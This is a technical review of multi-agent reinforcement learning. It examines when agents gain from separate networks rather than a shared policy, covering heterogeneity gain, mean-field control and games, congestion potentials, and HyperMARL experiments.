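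If the inner functions are Schur-concave, the gain is zero for any outer function that meets the model's conditions. Under any allocation, all agents can switch to the team's average division of effort. Each task then receives the same total effort, split equally among the agents, so no task's score falls.

The outer function is harder to analyse, because changing the allocation can change the total score, and majorisation only compares lists with the same total. Amir and colleagues therefore assumed that scores are never negative, that a task with no effort scores 0, and that the total score is constant. Under these assumptions, a strictly Schur-convex outer function makes the gain zero, because the team does best with the most uneven scores possible and can get them by putting everyone on one task.

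These results suggest that agents earn more reward by behaving differently when the inner function is higher for concentrated effort within each task and the outer function is higher for even scores across tasks. The minimum of the maximum fits this pattern but doesn't meet the conditions for a guaranteed gain, because the minimum doesn't rise when only a higher-scoring task improves. Amir and colleagues directly calculated the gains for combinations of minimum, mean and maximum.

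### When agents can't divide their effort

Whether a team gains from specialising can depend on whether each agent can divide its effort, as a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game often used in research, shows. Several colonels each divide an army of the same size among battlefields, against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. The team wins a battlefield if its combined troops outnumber the opponent's. Only the totals matter, so identical colonels can do as well as specialised ones. If troops under different colonels fought less well together, specialising would help, unless the best plan was to send everyone to one battlefield.

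In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food. Equally skilled agents can collect an item of level L, worth L points, if at least L of them stand on it. As with the colonels, only the total at each item matters. Six agents facing three items of level 2 can collect 2 points if they all go to the same item and 6 if a pair goes to each. The averaging argument that makes the gain zero for colonels fails here because an agent can't split itself between items.

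In the target game with two agents and two targets, the team's reward can be the agents' mean effort on whichever target receives less. If the agents can divide their effort, they gain nothing by behaving differently, because the team earns the maximum of 1/2 when each agent gives half its effort to each target. If each agent has to choose one target, the team earns 1/2 when they choose different targets and 0 when they choose the same one.

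### Learning in the matrix game

Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by using MAPPO to train teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one. They measured the gain as the reward with separate networks minus the reward with a shared network. In the simplest test, four agents allocated effort among four tasks in a single step, without observing anything. The researchers trained for 12 million steps with each of 9 random seeds.

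The table lists the predicted gain and the average measured gain for the most informative combinations. Each combination's name starts with the outer function, so "minimum of maximum" means the minimum over tasks of the maximum over agents.

| Reward | Best outcome for the team | Divisible effort: predicted | Divisible effort: measured | One task each: predicted | One task each: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
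| Minimum of maximum | Every task covered | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of maximum | As many tasks covered as possible | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of mean | Total effort spread evenly | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum of minimum | All agents on the same task | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum of maximum | One agent fully on any task | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent had to choose one task, the measured gains matched the predictions exactly. When agents could divide their effort between tasks, the positive gains were slightly smaller than predicted.

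The comparison leaves out randomised identical policies. In the theory, agents count as homogeneous only if their effort allocations are equal, so two agents that draw different targets from the same random policy don't count. Agents that choose uniformly at random cover all four tasks 9.4% of the time and 68% of the tasks on average. Measured against that policy, the gain from choosing different tasks falls from 1 to 0.91 for the minimum of the maximum, and from 0.75 to 0.32 for the mean of the maximum.

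The experiment measured a gain of exactly 0.75 for the mean of the maximum, which is possible only if the shared-network team covered one task in four. Its agents must therefore all have chosen the same task. They may have been taking their most probable action during measurement instead of sampling actions at random. The measured gains therefore show how much reward a team loses when its agents take identical actions, which can be much more than it loses when they have identical policies.

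Separate networks can also do worse. In one test of the maximum of the minimum, eight agents each chose one of eight tasks, and the team earned a reward only if all eight chose the same task. Agents with separate networks often failed to do so, and the measured gain was −0.75 (standard deviation 0.5 across 8 seeds), where the theory predicts 0. Amir and colleagues report that longer training moves such negative gains towards zero, so they reflect slower learning rather than a lower maximum reward.

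### Capturing goals, tag and football

In the multi-goal capture task, two simulated robots move towards two goals. A robot's effort towards goal A is its distance from goal B divided by the sum of its distances from both goals. The effort is 1 at goal A, 0 at goal B and 1/2 halfway between them. Each robot observes where the goals are relative to itself, and the team receives a reward at every step.

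After 30 million frames (simulated steps) with each of 9 seeds, the gain was 0.21 for the minimum of the maximum and 0.12 for the mean of the maximum. These were the two combinations for which the theory predicted a positive gain. Under the minimum of the maximum, robots with a shared network took almost the same path to a point between the goals. Robots with separate networks split up, and even exaggerated the split by taking widely diverging routes instead of heading directly for their goals.

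Amir and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains to how easily a shared network can find a good policy. Two robots in the same place earn 1/2 under the mean of the maximum wherever they are, because each robot's two efforts add up to 1. Under the minimum of the maximum, they earn 1/2 only if they are equally far from both goals, and the shared-network teams seldom were. Part of the larger gain therefore arises because a good shared policy is hard to learn.

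When the reward was highest with all robots at one goal, the separate networks did slightly worse. The gain was −0.08 for the maximum of the minimum and −0.07 for the maximum of the mean, but the standard deviations were about as large as the gains themselves.

In two-against-two tag, two trained chasers pursue two escapers around obstacles, and the reward depends on which escapers each chaser catches. A catch is all or nothing, so the predictions for indivisible effort apply. Training again ran for 30 million frames with each of 9 seeds. The gain was 3.47 for the minimum of the maximum, which rewards the team only if it catches both escapers. Chasers with a shared network tended to chase the same escaper. The gain was 1.68 for the minimum of the mean, whose predicted gain is positive only when effort is indivisible.

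The theory also predicts a positive gain in tag for the mean of the maximum. The measured gain averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44, which offers little support for the prediction. In a larger version with eight chasers and three escapers, the two rewards with positive predicted gains had average gains of 1.24 and 0.11. Amir and colleagues also tested three rewards as controls. Their gains were negative, as low as −3.71, so agents with separate networks did worse when the reward didn't favour different behaviour.

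They also trained two football players against a scripted defender, adding a reward for closeness to the ball and the defender to the usual reward for moving the ball towards the goal. Only the added reward fits the theory. The gain was 1.76 when the added reward was the minimum of the maximum and 1.18 when it was the mean of the maximum. It was close to zero for the mean of the mean and the minimum of the minimum, so football alone didn't produce the gain. But the added reward directly encourages one player to cover the ball and the other to cover the defender, so the experiment tests the reward formula more than it tests what wins football matches.

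### Searching for rewards that favour differences

Designers can also choose functions between the minimum, mean and maximum, such as a softmax average. It weights each input x by eᵗˣ, where t is called the temperature. A temperature of zero gives the mean, a large positive temperature approaches the maximum and a large negative one approaches the minimum. With two agents, two targets and an outer temperature of zero or below, the gain with divisible effort is at least eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1) − 1/2, where t is the inner temperature. This bound is 0 at t = 0, 0.38 at t = 2 and 0.49 at t = 5.

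Amir and colleagues built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), to search automatically for rewards that favour agents that behave differently. It trains two teams in the same environment, one with separate networks and one with a shared network. It then calculates how a small change to the reward's parameters would affect how far the first team's return exceeds the second's, and adjusts the parameters to increase that difference. By adjusting them in the opposite direction, it can also search for rewards under which a shared policy is sufficient.

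The search ran on multi-goal capture for 90 million frames with each of 13 seeds, first using softmax averages and then sums of powers. In both cases it arrived at a Schur-convex inner function and a Schur-concave outer one, as the theory predicts. It also recovered from a deliberately bad start, moving the inner temperature from −5 to about 23 and the outer from 5 to about −17 after 100 million frames, averaged over three seeds.

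The search supports the theory in a setting with movement, but it was limited to reward functions that the theory already covers. It also requires a differentiable simulator and is not guaranteed to converge to the best parameters.

### When a shared network is enough

A positive heterogeneity gain means that agents should behave differently, which doesn't always require separate networks. In the basic version of multi-goal capture, the robots couldn't sense each other. Amir and colleagues added a sensor that measures how close other robots are and gradually increased its range. With the minimum of the maximum as the reward, the gain shrank to zero as the range grew, because robots with a shared network learned to go to different goals.

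The sensor readings work much like agent identifiers, because robots in different positions receive different readings. The researchers ran this test with only four seeds.

Differences in behaviour that depend on agents' observations may be less reliable outside a simulator. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok found such differences brittle in simulations and in experiments with real robots (*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Their method for training agents with different policies was more robust to noise during and after training. A designer may therefore prefer separate networks even when a shared one can learn the right behaviour.

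How movement affects the gain is still an open question. The curvature test uses only the reward, but the way actions change the environment can also make different behaviour useful. For example, if two robots have to pass through a doorway too narrow for both, one has to wait while the other goes through, even if the team's reward is highest when both reach the same goal. The test predicts no gain for that reward.

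## When one randomised policy is enough in large populations

Suppose 500 agents each choose one of four targets uniformly at random. The number of agents at each target averages 125, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 1/4 × 3/4), or about 10. The agents therefore spread out almost evenly, even though their policies are identical. By contrast, four agents using this policy cover all four targets only about 9% of the time.

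| Agents | Average per target | Standard deviation | Chance of covering all four targets | Average share of agents that would have to move for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 9% | 32% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 | 98.7% | 15% |
| 100 | 25 | 4.3 | almost 100% | 7% |
| 500 | 125 | 9.7 | almost 100% | 3% |

The standard deviation of a target's share of the agents is 0.43/√N for N agents, so it halves when the population quadruples.

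An almost even split is good enough only if the reward changes gradually with the agents' distribution. The 500 agents put exactly 125 on each target about once in 11,000 attempts, so they would almost never receive a reward that requires a perfect split.

### Mean-field control and mean-field games

Mean-field theory uses this averaging to simplify problems with many interchangeable agents. As Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it replaces the individual agents with one representative agent that interacts with the mean field, the distribution of the population over states. If μₜ(s) is the share of agents in state s at time t, the next distribution is

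μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) π(a | s, μₜ) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, π is the policy and P gives the probability of moving to state s′. In an infinite population, the agents' separate random draws average out, so the mean field follows a predictable path unless a random shock hits all the agents at once. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, point out that agents who know the dynamics and have agreed on a policy can calculate this path in advance. Each then needs to observe only its own state.

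*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) defines the solution in mean-field control as the single policy that maximises the population's average return when every agent follows it. In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own return and takes the population's path as given, because one agent among infinitely many cannot change it. A policy is an equilibrium if it is a best reply to the path that results when everyone follows it.

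If four targets are equally good and agents earn less at crowded ones, both approaches lead to uniform random choice.

### Why identical policies lose nothing in an infinite population

Bayraktar and Kara illustrate the effect of population size with agents that choose between two places at every step. The cost is the difference between the share of agents at one place and one half. Two agents that start together and toss fair coins have an expected cost of 0.25 at the next step, while agents with different policies can separate and have zero cost. With N agents tossing coins, the expected cost is roughly 0.4/√N, which is 0.04 for 100 agents and 0.018 for 500. In an infinite population, it is zero.

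The loss shrinks even faster under some cost functions. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, use a similar example in which the cost is the sum of the squared differences at the two places. With coin tosses, the cost per step is then 1/(2N), which is 0.25 for two agents and 0.001 for 500.

Much of the work on mean-field control assumes that all agents use the same policy. Sanjari and colleagues instead allowed agents to have different policies and to coordinate using everyone's states and past actions. They proved that in an infinite population, at least one optimal policy is still identical for all agents. Under that policy, each agent draws its actions independently and needs to know only its own state and the mean field. The theorem requires continuous costs and dynamics, and closed and bounded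 sets of states and actions.

The proof starts from an optimal joint policy for N agents. Because the agents are interchangeable, randomly shuffling their roles doesn't change the expected cost. Some optimal joint policy is therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping agents leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Exchangeable agents can still coordinate closely. In the two-target game, one coin toss could decide which agent gets A, and the other would get B.

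Such close coordination becomes impossible as the group grows. De Finetti's theorem shows that infinitely many exchangeable agents behave as if each drew independently from one common distribution, which may itself be random. Sanjari and colleagues use this result to show that the optimal joint policies approach a randomised policy shared by all agents. They also prove that the infinite-population policy is nearly optimal for large finite teams.

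Coordination matters less in a large group because even targets assigned by shuffling a fixed set of tickets are almost independent. Suppose a designer shuffles 500 tickets, 125 for each of four targets, and gives one to each agent. If one agent's ticket is for target A, the chance that another agent's is also for A is 124/499, or 24.8%, compared with 25% if the agents chose independently. With four agents and one ticket per target, the chance is zero.

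Identical policies can also be optimal in small teams if the problem is convex, which roughly means that averaging different plans never makes the result worse. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) proves this for a class of convex teams, but for non-convex teams it guarantees only an exchangeable optimum. The two-target game isn't convex, because averaging "go to A" and "go to B" gives a coin toss, which yields less reward than sending one agent to each target.

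### How quickly the error shrinks

Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* that if N agents all follow the same policy, their average return differs from the infinite-population return by at most C/√N, where C doesn't depend on N.

The bound assumes that the agents are interchangeable and affect one another only through the shares of agents in each state and taking each action. Rewards must be bounded. Rewards, transition probabilities and policies must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in these shares. A rule such as "switch to target B as soon as more than half the agents are at A" breaks this condition, because the agents' behaviour changes abruptly when the share at A passes one half.

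In the proof, the agents' random actions and movements add an error of order 1/√N to the population's distribution at every step. Errors from earlier steps can also grow by a factor of up to L = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) per step, where L_P measures how strongly the population's distribution affects an agent's transition probabilities and L_Π measures how strongly it affects the policy. The bound requires γL < 1, where γ is the discount factor, so that discounting outweighs the growth in errors. If neither the transitions nor the policy depends on the population, L is 1 and any γ below 1 satisfies the condition.

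Gu and colleagues compare how one policy performs in a finite and an infinite population, so their bound doesn't show how much N agents could gain by using different policies. Bayraktar and Kara instead measure the loss against the best that a fully informed team could achieve, even if its agents used different policies. With finitely many states and actions, the part of their bound that comes from population size also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

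The number of targets matters as well as the number of agents. In Gu and colleagues' bound, C grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions, and *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same growth in a related model. If a covering task has as many targets as agents, the numbers of states and actions both grow with N, so their square roots cancel the 1/√N improvement. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the share of occupied actions in such a task falls towards 63% as N grows.

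In some anti-coordination games, outcomes depend on the number of agents at a target instead of their share. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2021) lists as a basic assumption that the population's influence doesn't change with its size. Radio channels violate this assumption. In a population of 500, a single transmitter on a channel is 0.2% of the agents and succeeds, while two are 0.4% and both fail.

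Carmona and Laurière note that mean-field approximations are also less accurate when the agents differ. If the population consists of several groups, agents can instead share a policy within each group. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) extends the optimality result to these policies.

### Agreeing on the policy

Agents in an infinite population can still lose reward if they choose their policies separately. In another example by Bayraktar and Kara, the cost is zero if the agents split evenly between two places or all go to the first. Tossing a fair coin and always going to the first place are therefore both optimal, provided that everyone uses the same policy.

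Suppose half the agents toss coins and the other half always go to the first place. Three-quarters of the population ends up there, and the agents lose 1/4 at every step. A shared network would avoid this loss because all the agents would use the same policy. Separately trained agents would need some way to agree on a policy.

### Two roads and Rosenthal's potential

Selfish choices can harm a large population much more than identical policies do. In a congestion game, each agent chooses one or more resources, such as roads, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes k minutes when k drivers use it.

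If 60 drivers take the narrow road, both roads take 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. (The game is also in equilibrium with 59 drivers there.) A planner minimising the average travel time would send only 30 drivers down the narrow road. They would take 30 minutes and the other 70 would take 60, for an average of 51. A 31st driver would save 29 minutes by moving to the narrow road, but would delay the 30 drivers already there by a minute each.

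An identical randomised policy comes close to the planner's result. If every driver takes the narrow road with probability 0.3, the average travel time is 51.2 minutes, about 13 seconds more than with the best fixed assignment. In the symmetric selfish equilibrium, each driver takes the narrow road with probability 59/99, or about 0.6, and expects to travel for 60 minutes, about nine minutes longer than under the 0.3 policy. Selfishness therefore adds far more travel time here than using identical policies does. As the population grows, mean-field control gives a probability of 0.3 and the mean-field game gives 0.6.

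Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has a potential, a single function that tracks how each agent's cost changes when it switches. If nᵣ drivers use road r and cᵣ(k) is its travel time with k drivers, the potential is

Φ = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

When a driver moves from road r to road s, the potential loses the term cᵣ(nᵣ) and gains cₛ(nₛ + 1), so it changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time. If drivers switch one at a time and only when they save time, the potential falls with each switch. The drivers can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so the switching must stop, and it stops at a pure Nash equilibrium.

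In the example, the potential is k(k + 1)/2 + 60(100 − k), which is lowest at k = 59 and k = 60. Total travel time is k² + 60(100 − k), which is lowest at k = 30. Agents that each learn to reduce their own travel time can therefore settle reliably on a result that is poor for the group.

A designer can fix this by changing the individual costs. Suppose each driver on the narrow road also pays a toll equivalent to k − 1 minutes, for the delay they cause the others. The narrow road then costs each driver the equivalent of 2k − 1 minutes, the potential equals total travel time, and selfish drivers settle at k = 30. A team reward has a similar effect because it serves as a potential that agents try to increase, though they can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

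### Why dislike of crowds helps learning

Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who helped to found the theory of mean-field games, gave a condition under which such a game has only one equilibrium. Let r(x, μ) be the reward for being at place x when the population has distribution μ. The reward is monotone if, for any two distributions μ and ν,

Σₓ [r(x, μ) − r(x, ν)] [μ(x) − ν(x)] ≤ 0.

Roughly, places become less rewarding as they gain agents. The condition is strict if the sum is negative whenever μ and ν differ.

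The uniqueness proof is short for a game played once. Suppose μ and ν are both equilibria. Agents facing μ can't gain by switching to ν, so Σ r(x, μ)[μ(x) − ν(x)] is at least zero. Agents facing ν can't gain by switching to μ, so Σ r(x, ν)[ν(x) − μ(x)] is also at least zero. Adding these sums gives the expression in the monotonicity condition, so that expression is at least zero. Under the strict condition, this is possible only if μ and ν are the same. For games with many steps, the standard result also assumes that the crowd doesn't affect how agents move and that its effect on the reward is separate from the effect of the agent's action.

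Suppose there are four targets and an agent at target x receives −μ(x), so it loses reward in proportion to the share of agents there. The sum is then −Σ[μ(x) − ν(x)]², so the condition holds strictly and the only equilibrium is an even split. If the reward is +μ(x), agents benefit from gathering and the sum has the opposite sign. An even split over any non-empty set of targets is then an equilibrium, which gives 15 equilibria. In the best of these, everyone is at one target and each agent receives 1, compared with 1/4 when agents split evenly over all four.

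By this measure, anti-coordination is easier than coordination. Agents that dislike crowds have a reason to leave an overcrowded target, which pushes the population back towards equilibrium. If agents like crowds instead, a small initial majority can draw everyone else to a target that isn't the best one.

Learning can still overshoot. If all 100 drivers switched each day to whichever road was faster the day before, they would all alternate between the roads forever. Methods that average over past experience avoid this. Benjamin and Abate, whose grid-world tests cover both kinds of game, use a form of online mirror descent. It evaluates the current policy against the distribution that policy produces, adds the resulting action values to those from earlier rounds, and makes actions with higher totals more likely. Mathematicians have proved that versions of this method converge in monotone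 mean-field games.

A unique equilibrium may not be good for the group. The two-road game is monotone, and its only mean-field equilibrium has the drivers averaging 60 minutes instead of 51. Uniqueness also applies only to the population's distribution, not to which agent goes where. Four agents who each want a target to themselves have 24 pure equilibria, all with the same distribution of one agent per target. In a large population, a randomised policy can nearly reproduce the right distribution without choosing among the assignments, but a group of four still has to settle on one.

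### Separate learners in a sensor-coverage game

Potentials can also help small groups of agents that learn separate policies. *A Scalable Game Theoretic Approach for Coordination of Multiple Dynamic Systems* (Shibl and Gupta, 2024) studies Markov potential games, which extend Rosenthal's idea to games with many steps. In these games, whenever one agent changes its policy, its expected return changes by exactly as much as the potential does.

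The agents used independent natural policy gradient, in which each agent adjusts its own policy to raise its own return. In each state, every action has a score that determines its probability. The method raises that score in proportion to the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Earlier work had shown that this method converges to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games if the steps are small enough, but each agent needed to know every other agent's state and action.

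Shibl and Gupta tested whether information about nearby agents would be enough. In their sensor-coverage simulation, 20 agents moved around a 5 by 5 grid, each linked to two others in a ring. An agent's reward rose with its own chance of detecting something and fell with its neighbours' chances, so it earned more by watching places they didn't. Away from the edges, agents moved in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.05. The discount factor was 0.9.

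Each agent learned using information only from others within κ links. As κ increased, the policies came closer to those learned with full information, which in this ring meant κ = 10. Shibl and Gupta also derived a bound on how much an agent could still gain by changing its policy. The bound is γ^(κ+1) times the largest possible return, where γ is the discount factor. It is loose for γ = 0.9, since it allows a gain of 53% of that return at κ = 5.

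In the simulation, separate learners handle an anti-coordination task in a potential game. Shibl and Gupta call the result optimal, but their proof establishes only an approximate Nash equilibrium, which could be worse for the team than another arrangement. They also didn't train a shared policy for comparison, so the study doesn't measure how much worse identical policies would have performed.

Twenty agents are too few for random choice to spread them well over 25 cells. If each picked a cell uniformly at random, they would occupy about 14 cells on average, compared with 20 if each had its own.

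## Matrix-game experiments with shared and separate networks

Agents in a small team often pick the same action when they choose at random, so they have to learn to take different ones. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and Albrecht (2024) tested how well agents with shared and separate networks learn to do this. They used one game that rewards different actions and another that rewards matching ones.

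In both games, each of n agents chooses one of n actions. An agent's reward depends on k, the number of agents, including itself, that chose its action. The agent receives 1/k in the Specialisation game and 1/(n − k + 1) in the Synchronisation game. The table gives the rewards in a team of four.

| Agents on the same action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
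| Synchronisation | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

Tessera and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE using separate networks, one shared network, or one shared network with agent identifiers. They kept the total number of weights roughly equal across the three set-ups, so each separate network had to be smaller.

### Sixteen agents in the repeated game

In a 2025 revision, the agents played ten consecutive rounds, and before each round every agent saw all the agents' choices from the previous one. Training lasted 10,000 steps for each of ten random seeds. The table compares the average rewards for 16 agents with two calculated benchmarks.

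| 16 agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identifiers | Uniform random choice | All on one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.644 | 0.0625 |
| Synchronisation | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.067 | 1 |

The shared network appears to be good at matching, but the results don't show that separate networks are good at differing. The separate networks earned no more in Specialisation than agents that choose uniformly at random, and they also scored at the random level in Synchronisation. Uniform choice in Synchronisation earns (1 − 1/nⁿ)/(n − 1), or about 1/(n − 1), and the separate networks earned close to this with 4, 8 and 16 agents. With 16 agents, their scores give no sign that they had learned either game.

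The small size of the separate networks may have slowed their learning. The listed weight counts imply that each of the 16 networks had only 4 hidden units, compared with 64 in the shared network. Four units are enough to represent "always choose action 7", so the agents could have kept to a perfect arrangement if they had found one. They also faced 16¹⁶ possible observations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and almost never saw the same one twice.

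Another difficulty for separate learners in synchronisation is that the reward hardly rises until nearly all the agents choose the same action. The reward goes from 1/16 to 1/15 when a second agent joins the first on an action, but doubles from 1/2 to 1 when the last agent joins the other 15.

The shared network earned 1/16 in Specialisation, which is what agents earn if they all choose the same action and is far below the 0.644 that identical policies can earn. Watching the previous round doesn't help as it does in the keep-or-redraw example, because every agent sees the same list of actions and, without an identifier, can't tell which entry is its own.

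With identifiers, the shared network did only slightly better in Specialisation. The agents' total reward in that game equals the number of occupied actions, so a score of 0.13 means 16 agents occupied about two actions on average. In Synchronisation, the identifiers lowered the score. If 15 agents match and one differs, the average reward is 0.47, so a score of 0.55 means all the agents matched in at least one round in seven, but not in every round.

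### Sampling or taking the most probable action

Tessera and colleagues don't say whether agents in the repeated game sampled their actions during evaluation or took the most probable one. This can determine the shared network's score. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best identical policy in Specialisation, so training pushes a shared policy towards it.

A trained network's policy is never perfectly uniform, so one action is slightly more probable than the rest. If every agent takes that action during evaluation, the team's score drops from about 0.64 to 0.06, even though the policy is almost the best possible. The reported score of 0.06 is hard to explain any other way, because a shared policy that scored this low with sampled actions would have had to learn the worst available behaviour.

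The one-step games in the 2024 version of the paper support this explanation. The agents in these games sampled their actions, observed nothing, and trained with five seeds. In that version, Synchronisation gave a reward of 1 if all the agents chose the same action and 1/n otherwise.

| One-step game | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation: separate networks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
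| Specialisation: shared network | 0.749 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Specialisation: shared network with identifiers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Specialisation: uniform choice (calculated) | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.656 |
| Synchronisation: separate networks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Synchronisation: shared network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Synchronisation: shared network with identifiers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

In Specialisation, the shared network's scores match those of uniform random choice almost exactly. The network learned the best policy available to it, but the team still lost 25% to 35% of the reward by sharing. The repeated-game results alone would misleadingly suggest a loss of 94% for 16 agents, and Amir and colleagues' measured gains seem to have the same problem.

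Taking the most probable action can also make a shared network look better than it is. The score of 0.30 for eight agents in Synchronisation had a standard deviation of 0.35, which is exactly what five runs give if one reaches 1 and four stay at 1/8. Eight agents choosing at random all match about once in two million attempts, so four of the runs probably never received the full reward. Tessera and colleagues note that this shared network would score 1 if the agents took their most probable actions. A network with random weights would also score 1, because agents with the same policy and the same observation have the same most probable action. If the repeated game was evaluated this way, the perfect score for 16 agents in Synchronisation is not evidence of learning.

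The revised paper also reports new runs of the one-step games, with the graded Synchronisation reward and up to 32 agents. In Specialisation, a shared network with identifiers now earned nearly the maximum at every team size, but without identifiers its score fell as the team grew. In Synchronisation, both kinds of shared network stayed at the maximum, while separate networks did well in small teams but worse in larger ones. Identifiers can be enough for a shared network to specialise across 32 agents when the agents have nothing else to observe. The earlier score of 0.73 with only eight agents suggests the result also depends on the details of training.

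### Why agents with identifiers still behave alike

A shared network that receives agent identifiers can represent a different policy for each agent, so its poor scores in the repeated game can't be due to the limit on identical policies.

A shared network's training updates add together the changes based on each agent's experience, and these changes can interfere. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's score for action A is the sum of one weight for each active input. In the 16-agent game, an agent has 16 active inputs that record the last round and one that identifies the agent. If agent 1 should choose A more often, a training step might raise each of its 17 active weights by one, which raises its score for A by 17. Agent 2 uses 16 of the same weights, so its score for A rises by 16.

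Now suppose agent 2 should choose A less often. Its update lowers its 17 active weights by one unit, which undoes agent 1's changes to the weights they share. After both updates, agent 1's score has risen by 1 and agent 2's has fallen by 1. With separate networks, the same updates would have raised agent 1's score by 17 and lowered agent 2's by 17. With a shared network, the scores still move apart, but much more slowly, and any random error in the shared weights moves both scores in the same direction.

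Researchers measure this interference with the cosine similarity of two agents' gradients, which are the lists of weight changes that their experiences call for:

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|).

*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026), which studies networks that learn several tasks at once, gives the usual interpretation of gradient similarity. The gradients are aligned if it is positive, orthogonal if it is zero, and in conflict if it is negative. In the simplified network, the similarity is −16/17, or about −0.94. If the identifier were the only input, the agents would share no weights and the similarity would be 0. In a coordination game, where both agents should favour the same action, it would be about +0.94, and each agent's experience would speed up the other's learning.

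In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between agents' gradients during training. They also trained a version of the shared network that received only the agent's identifier, not the previous round. They conclude that shared networks suppress differences in behaviour largely because agents' gradients interfere with each other, and that feeding identifiers and observations into one network makes the interference worse.

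The good results with identifiers in the one-step game fit this conclusion. The comparison in the repeated game is weaker evidence, because removing the observations also shrank the network from 18,512 weights to 2,128 for 16 agents. An identifier-only network suits Specialisation, where a fixed assignment earns the full reward, but not tasks that require observations. For example, a robot that ignores its observations can't find a moving target.

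Negative similarity isn't always a fault in the network, because if two agents need to take different actions after the same observation, their experiences have to pull any shared weights in opposite directions. This interference becomes a problem when the weights that distinguish the agents change too slowly to compensate. Interference also doesn't explain the limit on a shared network without identifiers, which would remain even if training were perfect.

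### A network that generates each agent's weights

Tessera and colleagues propose a remedy called HyperMARL, which uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes an agent's identifier and generates the weights of that agent's policy and, in most of the experiments, its critic. The agent's observation goes only into the generated policy. The agents share one hypernetwork, but each acts with its own weights.

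The experiments used two forms of hypernetwork. In the linear form, agent i's weights are θᵢ = Wᵢ + b, where Wᵢ is a list of weights for that agent alone and b is a list common to all agents. Without b, this would be equivalent to training separate networks. The other form passes a learned code for each agent through a hidden layer. Agents whose codes become similar receive similar weights, so the hypernetwork can learn how much the agents should differ. Unlike some other methods, it doesn't require the designer to add a reward for being different or choose a level of diversity in advance.

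In the simplified network, the linear form gives the 16 inputs for the last round weights of Wᵢ + b, where Wᵢ is agent i's own list and b is the common list. When an update from agent 1's experience raises its score for A, W₁ and b both rise by one unit per input, so agent 1's score rises by 32 and agent 2's by 16. Agent 2's opposite update then cancels the change to b, leaving agent 1's score up by 16 and agent 2's down by 16. With identifiers as ordinary inputs, the same pair of updates moved each score by only 1. The gradients still conflict, with a similarity of −1/2, but the conflict no longer cancels most of the learning.

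Training a hypernetwork first averages the gradients for each agent's generated weights over that agent's experience, then combines these averages to update the hypernetwork. An ordinary shared network applies every sample directly to the common weights, which mixes observation noise with the differences between agents. Tessera and colleagues found that the hypernetworks' updates varied less during training than an ordinary shared network's. They describe this lower variation as correlated with better performance, not as a demonstrated cause of it.

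In *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination*, Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied shared hypernetworks to teams of robots with different capabilities. They started from the same trade-off between efficient learning and varied behaviour.

### Four agents collecting food

The main test of different behaviour was Dispersion, a simulated task in which four agents move around a plane to collect four pieces of food. Each agent observes where the food is relative to itself, and gets a reward for collecting a piece and a small penalty for every step. The team does best if each agent heads for a different piece. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the revised paper, training ran for 20 million steps with each of ten seeds.

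Tessera and colleagues used independent PPO and MAPPO, and gave identifiers to the agents in every shared network. With both algorithms, separate networks learned the best behaviour, but ordinary shared networks did not. MAPPO with a shared network was still improving after 20 million steps, so the researchers extended its training to 40 million, but it settled at a lower return. Both forms of hypernetwork matched the separate networks in final return and learned about as quickly.

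To measure how differently the agents behaved, the researchers gave the trained policies the same one million observations and calculated the average distance between the agents' action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical policies) to 1. The hypernetworks produced about as much behavioural diversity as separate networks, and ordinary shared networks produced less, which is consistent with the returns.

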